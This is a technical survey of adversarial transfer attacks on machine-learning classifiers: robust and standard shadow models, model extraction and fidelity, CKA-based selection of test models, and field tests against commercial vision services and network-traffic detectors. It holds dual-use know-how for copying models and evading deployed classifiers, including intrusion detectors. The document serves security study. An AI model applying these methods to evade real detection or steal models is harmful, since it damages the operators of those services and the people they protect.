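Robust shadow models work much better than standard ones against robust targets, but they lead by only 8 points against standard targets. A standard shadow model can do better against a standard target if the two are closely related. Adversarial examples made with a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while those made with the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. The same happened with a small and a large EfficientNet and with a small and a large vision transformer.

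To explain the general advantage, Awad and colleagues looked at attributions, which measure how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. In an ostrich picture, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. If robust models depend on features that most models use, changes to those features should fool more models. The evidence is a few example pictures, which illustrate the idea more than they test it.

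Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum reached a different conclusion in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025). They ran nine attacks on 181 models, some undefended and some with published defences, and found that attackers do best when the shadow model and the target are both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended shadow models raised the error rate of undefended targets by an average of 71.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for attacks built on a moderately robust defended one. Against defended targets, the undefended shadow models raised the error rate by 2.5 points and the defended one by 9.0. ImageNet showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

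Fenaux and colleagues then tested whether more robust models make better sources among defended models alone. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten to attack the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the nine attacks, and they concluded that the shadow model's robustness is not a significant factor. That conclusion is too strong, because with ten shadow models a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

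### What could explain the disagreement

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Awad and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues both found that robust shadow models do better than standard ones against robust targets. The lack of correlation was found among defended models with different degrees of robustness, so it does not contradict a comparison of robust models with standard ones. The results do conflict on standard targets, against which robust shadow models did slightly better in one study and much worse in the other.

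The most likely explanation is the size of the attack relative to the changes the shadow model has learned to resist. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255, eight times as much. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and attacked them at the budgets RobustBench uses, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attack of that size often fails even on the shadow model, and an image that does not fool the shadow model is unlikely to fool other models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, for instance, a direct attack at 4/255 fooled four robust classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images.

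Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation, because they varied the attack budget within one design. On ImageNette, they compared transfer to a VGG-16 target from standard and adversarially trained shadow models:

| Attack budget | Standard shadow model | Adversarially trained shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| 8/255 | 28.7% | 52.1% |
| 16/255 | 61.7% | 96.5% |

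The advantage of adversarial training grew from 3.5 points to 34.8. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and against one target, a DenseNet-121, the adversarially trained model did worse than the standard one at 4/255 (65.3% versus 70.7%). The best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget, so Zhang's middle level of robustness isn't a fixed amount.

The choice of shadow models may also have contributed. Fenaux and colleagues took the undefended shadow models from each attack's original paper where they could, so the attacks may have suited those models better than the defended ones. One attack, LGV, retrains the shadow model before crafting adversarial examples. With this attack, the most robust shadow model raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as the undefended shadow models did (92.5). Fenaux and colleagues suspect the retraining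 removed the model's robustness.

An attacker who wants to match the target has to know whether it is defended. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this knowledge by treating the choice of models as a game between attacker and defender. Knowing the defender's choice made no difference in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and in the other 11 it raised the target's error by at most 1.04 points. An operator gains little by hiding whether the model is defended, mainly because the best strategy is to defend it most of the time, which an attacker can guess.

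### How test protocols inflate transfer

Most tests of transfer attacks accept any wrong label and allow changes of up to 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* showed in July 2026 how much the results depend on those rules. The study ran seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50, starting from 500 images that every model had classified correctly, and tested the resulting images on three other standard classifiers. The table compares OPS, the attack that transferred best, with PGD, the basic method of taking repeated small steps along the gradient.

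| Protocol | OPS fools the shadow model | OPS fools the targets | PGD fools the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% | 6.2% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 100.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 95.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

A test that allows large changes to a picture and accepts any wrong label can overstate transfer, because a large change may damage the picture enough to confuse any model, even one that shares no weakness with the shadow model. Targeted tests, which require a particular wrong label, mostly avoid this problem because general damage rarely leads a model to one specific label out of a thousand.

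Damage to the picture cannot fully explain these results, because PGD with the same budget of 16/255 fooled the other classifiers on only 6.2% of images. When the researchers ran PGD on a robust Swin-B transformer instead, it fooled standard classifiers on 78.5%. A smaller budget also weakens a genuine transfer attack, so part of the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% reflects a weaker attack rather than a more accurate measurement. Testing the targets on random changes of the same size would help separate the effect of image damage from that of genuine transfer.

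The usual protocol can also overstate the effect of architecture, because it tends to compare only standard models. At 4/255, the seven attacks crafted on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% to 2.2% of images, and attacks crafted on the robust model fooled the standard one on 1.4% to 6.4%. This is compatible with the deepfake results, where a shared backbone helped when the models were otherwise alike, because none of the 60 detectors had been adversarially trained.

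A low transfer rate to a robust target can be misleading too, since even a direct attack may rarely fool it. The researchers therefore divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Adversarial examples made with PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust vision transformer on 8.4% of images, a fifth of the 42.0% that a direct attack achieved. The researchers also tested systems that answer questions about pictures and differ only in the image encoder, the part that converts the picture into numbers. For two of the robust encoders, a transfer attack from one to the other succeeded on 11.6% of questions, and a direct attack on the target succeeded on 12.8%.

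Shared weaknesses were most obvious among purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes before an image reaches the classifier. The researchers crafted images at 4/255 through one public purifier and tested them on eight systems with other purifiers and one without a purifier. On average, 80.4% succeeded, compared with 25.7% of images crafted on the classifier alone.

But all these systems used the same classifier, so the attacker knew everything about the target except its purifier. The researchers respond that a shared classifier is not enough to make an attack transfer. Images crafted through a simple averaging filter fooled a system protected by DiffPure, a much stronger purifier, only 7.4% of the time, while images crafted through the public purifier fooled it 63.6% of the time. These results show that the attacker's choice of purifier matters, but they don't show how well the attack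 would work against a system whose classifier is also unknown.

### Choosing test models by similarity

An operator testing a model before release cannot try every shadow model an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing against some shadow models that are very similar to the target and some that are very different, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA).

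*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare neural networks. Individual neurons in two networks usually don't correspond to each other, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons, so CKA compares relationships between inputs instead. For each network, it measures how similarly the network represents the two images in every pair, then checks whether the two sets of similarities agree.

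Suppose that X is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and that Y is the same kind of table for a layer of the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the usual version of the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1.

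In a small example, two networks with one neuron each process four images. The first network's activations are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it groups the first two images together and the last two together.

| Second network's activations | CKA with the first network |
|---|---|
| −5, −5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The first row scores 1 because both networks group the images identically, and the sign and scale of the activations don't affect the score. In the last row, the second network groups the images in a way unrelated to the first.

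Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three shadow models, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or higher with the target model, and at least one about 0.35 or lower. They reason that similar models probably share many adversarial directions with the target, while dissimilar models may reveal directions that the similar ones miss. Mapping all those directions is impractical, so they use CKA as a substitute. The operator would then use regression to estimate the overall risk from the test results.

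The proposal includes no experiment and relies on measurements from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared many convolutional image classifiers. The CKA scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both suggested thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean, so an operator may struggle to find a published network that meets either one. Cox and Bunzel do say that each organisation should adjust the thresholds by experiment.

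It is also uncertain how well CKA predicts transfer. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree that predicted transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack, but their results varied between subsets of the data. They also found that complex networks such as DenseNet had low similarity to other networks, while complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. If low similarity meant low transfer, one would expect complex networks to be less vulnerable.

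The deepfake study gives another reason for doubt, because the property that mattered most there changed with the attack, and a single similarity score for two networks cannot reflect that. It does support testing against varied shadow models, since each one exposed different images. An operator who follows the proposal should choose shadow models that differ in pretraining, training data and robustness, and should count the images that at least one of them gets past the target, as well as the average across models. They can also measure each candidate's gradient alignment with the target, which has a closer theoretical link to transfer than CKA does.

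## Laboratory studies of extraction quality

None of the shadow models in the previous comparisons learned from the target's answers. An attacker who can query the target can use its answers to train a copy, a method called model extraction. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that more adversarial examples transfer when the copy matches the target's predictions. The experiments support this for nearly exact copies, which gave 100% transfer. Among less exact copies, those that agree with their targets about equally often can differ widely in how well their adversarial examples transfer.

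### Three measures of a copy

Write s(x) and f(x) for the labels that the copy and the target give to an input x, and y for the correct label. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals for an attacker:

| Measure | Definition | What the copy has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | P[ s(x) = y ] | The correct labels of test inputs |
| Fidelity | P[ s(x) = f(x) ] | The target's labels on test inputs, including its mistakes |
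| Functional equivalence | s(x) = f(x) for every possible x | The target's behaviour on all inputs |

Their definition of functional equivalence is stricter than the table's because it requires the models' full outputs, such as probabilities, to match, and not only the labels.

If the target and the copy each label 90 of 100 images correctly but make their ten mistakes on different images, both have a task accuracy of 90%, but the copy's fidelity is only 80% because the two models disagree on 20 images.

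Task accuracy has little bearing on transfer because it measures agreement with the true labels rather than the target. Functional equivalence guarantees transfer, since two models that agree on every input also agree on every adversarial example. Fidelity is harder to interpret because researchers usually measure it on ordinary data, while a transfer attack depends on agreement on altered inputs, P[ s(x′) = f(x′) ]. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who wants adversarial examples would care about fidelity on perturbed data, but few studies report it.

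Functional equivalence is also hard to confirm. The problem is NP-hard even when both neural networks' weights are known, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Equivalent networks can also have different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

### Query, label and train

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) studies extraction before presenting the detector of extraction queries for which it is best known. It describes extraction as a loop of querying, labelling and training that ends when the attacker runs out of queries. The method of Papernot and colleagues is one version of this loop.

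Most of the queries can be artificial. In one of the digit experiments, 100 real images grew into 102,400 queries over ten rounds.

### Copies made from a few real images

Juuti and colleagues copied two networks, one that recognises handwritten digits with about 98% test accuracy and one that recognises German traffic signs with about 95%. They measured fidelity as an average over classes, so that rare signs counted as much as common ones. To measure transfer, they allowed changes of up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range and four times the 16/255 common in image studies.

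The first experiment used copies trained on real images alone and compared targets that returned only labels with targets that returned a probability for every class. The table gives transfer rates for copies trained on 50 images per class.

| Attack | Labels only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong label | 48% | 65% |
| Digits, chosen label | 16% | 20% |
| Traffic signs, chosen label | 25% | 35% |

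Using probabilities rather than labels alone improved fidelity by at most 3 percentage points, to about 93% on digits and 47% on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues conclude that labels are enough for high fidelity, which they call prediction accuracy, and that probabilities help adversarial examples transfer. This is probably because probabilities indicate how quickly the target's output changes near an input.

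The next experiments added about 100,000 artificial queries. Each copy in this table started from ten real images per class:

| Target | How the attacker made new queries | Fidelity | Transfer, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot's method | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Steps towards randomly chosen classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs | Papernot's method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Steps towards randomly chosen classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
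| Traffic signs | Random colour changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The attacks in the last two rows began with the same kind of copy, which had a fidelity of 32.0% and a transfer rate of 16.9%. Random colour changes then improved fidelity more than steps towards other classes did, but improved transfer less. Juuti and colleagues think the colour changes helped fidelity because the attacker's images differed in contrast from the target's training data. Steps towards other classes probably helped transfer because they produced queries near the decision boundaries that an adversarial example has to cross.

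The reversal appears only when the attacker needs the target to give a specific wrong label. In a related test on traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as success, the attack worked at least 98% of the time, however the attacker had made the queries. With a budget that large, this easier test could hardly distinguish a good copy from a bad one.

Using a different architecture for the copy also affected fidelity and transfer differently. Juuti and colleagues tested five digit-recognition networks, with one to five layers, in every combination of target and copy. A copy more complex than its target almost always had at least as much fidelity as a copy with the target's own architecture, but transfer fell in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs. Adversarial examples also transferred better between deepfake detectors that shared a backbone, although nobody had trained those detectors to imitate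 each other.

A shadow model can have high fidelity on random pixels and still produce adversarial examples that rarely transfer. In the digit tests, an older extraction method that starts from random pixels had the highest agreement on random inputs, but its fidelity on real digits was 6.3% and its transfer rate for chosen labels was 1.1%.

### How close training can get

More queries eventually stop improving the copy, because training is partly random. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's exact training set-up and trained ten copies, then repeated the experiment with the target's starting weights and data order as well. Even then, small differences in the graphics processor's calculations produced different models.

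| Test inputs | Same starting weights and data order | Different starting weights and data order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples crafted on the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The 93.4% has become a standard figure for the limit of learned fidelity. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), for example, cite it in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* without naming the dataset. But Jagielski and colleagues also copied a classifier of house numbers with 97.6% fidelity from 4,000 queries, so the limit is not general. The 67.1% is more important for transfer because it shows that fidelity on ordinary images can greatly overstate agreement on altered ones, even for an attacker who knows everything about how the target was trained.

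In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) examined what determines fidelity when the target returns only labels. They trained 180 copies of each of three classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs and varied five factors. The table gives an example of each factor. Unless the table states otherwise, the target is a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and the attacker makes 45,000 queries with the original training images.

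| Factor | Comparison | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 targets with 93.61% and 97.14% accuracy, each copied with its own architecture | 93.50% and 96.84% |
| Copy's architecture | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | 95.44% and 96.84% |
| Pretraining | Unpretrained copy, artificial images; target unpretrained and pretrained | 68.34% and 51.01% |
| Attacker's data | ResNet-18 copy; original, similar and artificial images | 95.44%, 91.76% and 74.00% |
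| Number of queries | ResNet-34 copy; 1,000 and 45,000 | 81.79% and 96.84% |

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, but their own results show only a tendency. One copy agreed with its target 91.95% of the time although the target was only 91.76% accurate, and the clothing copies' fidelity exceeded their target's accuracy by more than 3 points.

The tendency exists because copies learn the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. Copies with the target's architecture reproduced 95% to 98% of its correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. Adversarial examples cause new mistakes, so a copy with high fidelity could still be poor at predicting where the target will fail. Oliynyk and colleagues did not measure transfer, so this is a conjecture. Their advice to choose an architecture that suits the attacker's data, rather than one that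 matches the target's, also concerns fidelity and may not hold for transfer.

An attacker can also overestimate how closely a copy matches its target by testing it only on artificial images. One copy agreed with its target on 97.50% of the artificial images held back for testing but only 74.00% of real photographs.

Defending a target with adversarial training can make it easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) found that copies of adversarially trained targets reached up to 1.2 times the fidelity of copies of ordinary ones. With 15,000 queries to classifiers of house numbers, fidelity was 57.5% for an ordinary target and 65.8% for the defended target that was easiest to copy. With 50,000 queries, the gap narrowed to less than 3 percentage points. They did not test whether attacks crafted on the copies fooled the targets, so a target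 that is easier to copy may not be easier to evade.

### High fidelity and uneven transfer in network traffic

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, November 2026) reported a case in which the benefit of the attack varied even though fidelity was almost constant. The target models classified rows of numbers describing network traffic as benign or malicious. One target was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The others were TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, pretrained models that receive labelled example rows along with each query instead of training on them.

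The traffic came from two public datasets. CIC-IDS2017 contains ordinary traffic and attacks, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of them infected by botnets. The researchers removed duplicate rows and any feature that could separate the two classes almost on its own, leaving 75 features in CIC-IDS2017 and 114 in N-BaIoT. In each of five runs, they trained the target on 2,000 labelled rows and tested it on 1,000 others. They then averaged the results.

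For each target, they trained a small neural network to reproduce the target's probabilities. They used that network's gradients to alter test rows in 50 steps, capping the change to each feature at between 0.05 and 0.50 standard deviations, and then submitted the altered rows to the target. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's answer on a row the target had originally classified correctly.

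Some of these changes would have happened without any attack, because a target can be sensitive to every disturbance of that size. Nassiri and colleagues therefore ran a noise control. They altered each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε, with the same limits on its final value, and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's:

gap = evasion rate − random-noise rate.

With XGBoost on N-BaIoT and a budget of 0.50, the attack changed 64.7% of the target's answers and noise changed 26.1%, a gap of 38.6 percentage points. In an earlier, similar comparison on digits, Juuti and colleagues found that one attack fooled the target 57.4% of the time and random changes fooled it 7.5% of the time.

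| Target | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 | Gap on N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20 (largest) | 0.543 at ε = 0.30 (largest) |
| TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05; 0.006 at ε = 0.50 | 0.001 at ε = 0.05; 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30 (largest) | 0.520 at ε = 0.10 (largest); 0.386 at ε = 0.50 |

Fidelity was about 0.98 to 0.99 throughout, while the gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.543. The two smallest gaps probably have different causes. On CIC-IDS2017 with the largest budget, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so the raw success rate was high mostly because the target was fragile. On N-BaIoT with the smallest budget, the changes were probably too small for either the attack or random noise to have much effect.

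High fidelity therefore did not ensure that the copy's gradients were much more useful than noise. But the study cannot show what a rise in fidelity would do, because fidelity hardly varied and much of the spread came from changes in the budget. The task also made high fidelity easy. All three targets were more than 99% accurate on unaltered rows, so any copy that was also 99% accurate would agree with them at least 98% of the time, even if it relied on different features.

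The noise control is useful but somewhat lenient. If the attack pushes every feature to its limit, its change has length ε√n for n features. Noise that changes each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε has a typical length of ε√(n/3), which is 58% as long. Noise that moved every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would give a stricter comparison and probably smaller gaps.

Nassiri and colleagues also let the attack alter every feature without checking that real traffic could produce the resulting row. Their rates therefore apply to attacks that change the classifier's input values directly, and an attacker who has to send actual packets might do much worse.

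### Exact copies of small networks

Jagielski and colleagues avoided the limits of training by recovering the target's weights directly. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. If the network has one hidden layer, an attacker can use the change in slope to calculate that unit's weights, up to a scaling factor. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can solve for the second with linear algebra.

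For larger networks, occasional errors in the recovered weights spoiled the copy, so the researchers held most of the recovered values constant and corrected the rest by training. They then used copies of digit classifiers to craft adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Parameters in the target | Queries (approximate) | Fidelity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
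| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 100% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | 99.95% | 100% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | 99.31% | 100% |

The largest copy disagreed with its target on about 69 of 10,000 test images, yet its transfer rate was 100%. Its fidelity was only slightly higher than that of the traffic copies, but unlike them, it shared most of the target's weights, so its gradients must have been close to the target's as well. Measuring the transfer rate for an independently trained network of the same design would show how much of the 100% came from exact copying.

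This method needs far more access than most services offer. The target must return raw outputs at 64-bit precision, and Jagielski and colleagues say that returning only labels, or slightly altering the probabilities, defeats the attack. The networks were also much smaller than the ResNet-34 classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues copied by training, which have about 21 million parameters, more than 50 times as many as the largest network here.

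Extraction of deeper networks has improved slowly but steadily. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes; earlier methods took at least 150 minutes. By September 2026, researchers were working on convolutional networks of unknown design (*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, 2026) and on recovery from labels alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026).

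### Perfect fidelity without transfer

A copy can have perfect fidelity and still be useless as a shadow model. Suppose every record has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The target labels a record positive if x₁ is above zero. One copy applies the same rule to x₂, and another applies it to the average of the two features. Both copies agree with the target on every record, so their fidelity is 100%.

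All three models label the record (0.5, 0.5) positive, and the attacker can change it by a total length of 0.8.

| Model the attacker uses | Direction of its gradient | Alignment with the target | Altered record | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | (1, 0) | 1 | (−0.30, 0.50) | Negative |
| Copy that reads x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.50, −0.30) | Positive |
| Copy that averages both | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (−0.07, −0.07) | Negative |

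The copy that uses x₂ has a gradient at right angles to the target's. An attack built on it fools the copy but does not change the feature that the target uses, so it fails against the target at any budget. An attack built on the averaging copy uses part of the budget on the irrelevant feature and achieves 71% of the effect of a direct attack, which is enough here. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer tracks this alignment between the copy's gradient and the target's. If the budget instead capped the change to each feature separately, the attack built on the averaging copy would do as well as a direct attack.

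Real copies rarely turn out as badly as the one that uses only x₂. A linear model trained in the ordinary way, with all its weights starting at zero, gives two identical features the same weight, which produces the averaging copy. But near-duplicates are common in real tables. For example, the original CIC-IDS2017 data contained both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance. Nassiri and colleagues removed both because each predicted the class too well by itself.

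Queries outside the ordinary data can resolve the ambiguity. If the attacker asks the target to label (0.5, −0.3), the answer "positive" rules out the copy that uses x₂. This may be why artificial queries near the decision boundaries improved transfer so much on traffic signs. Fidelity could also be measured better on records where the two features vary independently, because these would expose the bad copy. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends adding inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, which would work with two features. With hundreds of pixels, most such inputs are noise, and the digit tests showed that agreement on noise does not ensure transfer. Real inputs with small changes would be more relevant.

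### The missing experiment

To measure how transfer changes with fidelity, researchers would need to vary only the number of queries used to train the copy, keeping the target, the copy's architecture, the attack, its budget and the test images fixed. For each number of queries, they would train several copies from different starting weights. They would then record each copy's fidelity on ordinary and altered inputs, its gradient alignment with the target, and how much better its adversarial examples transfer than random noise. They could compare copies across query numbers to see how transfer rises with fidelity, and compare copies of equal fidelity to see how much transfer depends on other factors.

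Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, came close. They assumed an attacker who knows the target's architecture, has about 8% of its training data and recovers part of its weights through a hardware side channel. They trained copies with increasing amounts of weight information and attacked the target at a fixed budget of 0.031. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

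| Weight information | Fidelity | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Low | 77.13% | 54.49% |
| Medium | 87.54% | 5.69% |
| High | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| Complete | 100% | 0.0% |

Transfer rose steeply with fidelity, and adversarial examples made on a copy with about 91% fidelity worked almost as well as those made on the target itself. On traffic signs, even a copy with almost 99% fidelity was much less effective than the target. Without any weight information, the copy's fidelity was 98.01%, and the attack reduced the target's accuracy to 68.28%. With some of the target's weights known, fidelity rose to 98.77% and accuracy under attack fell to 43.5%. A direct attack on the target reduced its accuracy to 4.32%. The design cannot isolate the effect of fidelity, because knowing some of the target's weights probably also brings the copy's gradients closer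 to the target's.

Juuti and colleagues varied the number of real digits used to train the copy from 5 to 50 per class. Fidelity rose from 70% to 93%, and transfer to any wrong label rose from 20% to 48% when the target returned only labels. But they measured transfer on those same training images, so the test set changed along with the copy.

Other studies vary the extraction method instead. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) attacked a ResNet-34 target with adversarial examples made on copies from four extraction methods, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the copy was a VGG-16 network, transfer ranged from 16.49% to 67.03% depending on the method. The paper argues that a more similar copy makes the attack more successful, but the methods also choose different queries, so similarity is not all that varies. Combining results from separate papers does not solve this problem,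 because their perturbation budgets differ, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) uses many of the right measurements. It records fidelity on 10,000 test inputs and 4,000 random ones after each round of queries, and uses 1,000 inputs to test whether adversarial examples transfer from the copies to the targets. However, the targets can give different outputs for the same input, so even an ideal copy cannot always match them.

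No published experiment is known to have all the necessary controls. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that copies with high overall fidelity can still differ from their targets on particular inputs, and it lists adversarial transferability as an open question.

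## Field tests against commercial services

In a field test, researchers send altered inputs to a commercial service and see only its answers. The targets have included image recognition, machine translation, chatbots that read pictures, and the file classifier in Gmail. Published success rates range from near zero to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who trained the target, how large a change the researchers allowed, and what they counted as a success.

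### Hosted models trained on digits

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested three commercial services that trained classifiers for their customers. They uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and each service trained a model automatically. The researchers could not see the models' parameters, but they had chosen the training data and the ten classes.

MetaMind took 36 hours to produce a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The researchers trained a copy of it by extraction, starting from 150 digits that the classifier had not trained on. MetaMind's classifier then misclassified 84.24% of the digits they altered using the copy. They repeated the attack starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The second copy classified 67.00% of test digits correctly, compared with 81.20% for the first, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72%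 of the digits altered using it.

With shadow models built from 800 queries each, the adversarial examples fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. Both shadow models used logistic regression, a simple linear method. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model did too. With 2,000 better-chosen queries, the rate on Google rose to 97.72%.

These figures are weak evidence about services that train on their own data. Classifying digits is an easy task, and the attack changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, almost five times the 16/255 common in later image studies. The rates are also not adjusted for the models' existing errors, and the models already misclassified 5% to 8% of unaltered digits.

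Papernot and colleagues also tried to defend the Google model by adding adversarial examples to its training data. The retrained model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and 100% of altered ones. Proper adversarial training generates new examples at every training step, which Google's service did not support. When they trained a local model that way, using changes as large as the attack's, the attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

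### Four cloud vision services

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, and the vision services of Baidu and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. The providers had trained the models themselves on undisclosed data. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten classes and classifying faces as male or female. Google did not offer the second.

For each task, the researchers altered 200 pictures under each of 180 settings, making 36,000 in total. Each setting combined a shadow model with one of nine attack methods. Most of the shadow models were ResNets, which varied in depth, pretraining and training data. The perturbation limit was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26/255, which left faint but noticeable noise.

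Scoring the results was harder than in the laboratory, where the shadow model and the target usually share one set of labels. A cloud service has its own, much larger set, so it may label a picture from the shadow model's "weapon" class as "gun" or "knife". Mao and colleagues therefore read the labels each service gave the unaltered pictures and listed by hand the ones they would accept for each class.

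The services can return several labels for one picture, so the researchers ignored labels below 50% confidence for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which generally give lower values. They counted a misclassification if no acceptable label was left, and a match if the service returned the same wrong label as the shadow model.

Some of the lists of acceptable labels favour the services. For example, "Sports" is acceptable for a baseball, so an attack that removes "Baseball" but leaves "Sports" counts as a failure.

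The table gives the average rates for objects over the settings that used ResNets, along with a test of random changes.

| Service | Misclassification | Match | Misclassification with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The first two columns give the rates an attacker could expect from a setting picked at random. Aliyun's match rate is higher than its misclassification rate because a service can return both the right label and the wrong one. On faces, the average rates ranged from 2.8% for Amazon classifying women as men to 11.7% for Baidu classifying men as women. Mao and colleagues advise against using the results to rank the services because their thresholds and label lists differ.

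The last column is a reason to be cautious about the results in all the others. For this test, the researchers randomly moved every colour value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per picture until one fooled a shadow model. They used no gradients, yet these random changes beat the average attack on every service.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the overall length of a change matters more for transfer than the largest change to any one value. Across their attacks, misclassification correlated at more than 0.8 with overall length, but at most 0.41 with the largest single change. A simpler explanation is that longer changes do more general damage to the picture, as in laboratory tests with large budgets. The comparison with random patterns is not quite even, because several of the nine methods look for the smallest change that works, while the random patterns always used the whole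 budget. Still, a misclassification rate of 20% at this budget is weak evidence of a shared weakness.

### Laboratory conclusions that did not hold

Three laboratory conclusions did not hold for the cloud services. One was that adversarial examples transfer better from simpler shadow models. For objects, ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version produced a misclassification rate about 8 percentage points higher than both shallower and deeper versions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Demontis and colleagues varied complexity mainly through regularisation, while Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers.

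Another was that VGG networks are the best source of adversarial examples. On the cloud services, no architecture was consistently best.

Some attacks push an input further past the shadow model's decision boundary, until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Earlier work had found that a larger margin in the model's raw scores improves transfer, but it had no clear effect on transfer to Amazon or Aliyun. The margin in probabilities was a better predictor, perhaps because multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a constant widens the raw margin without changing any label.

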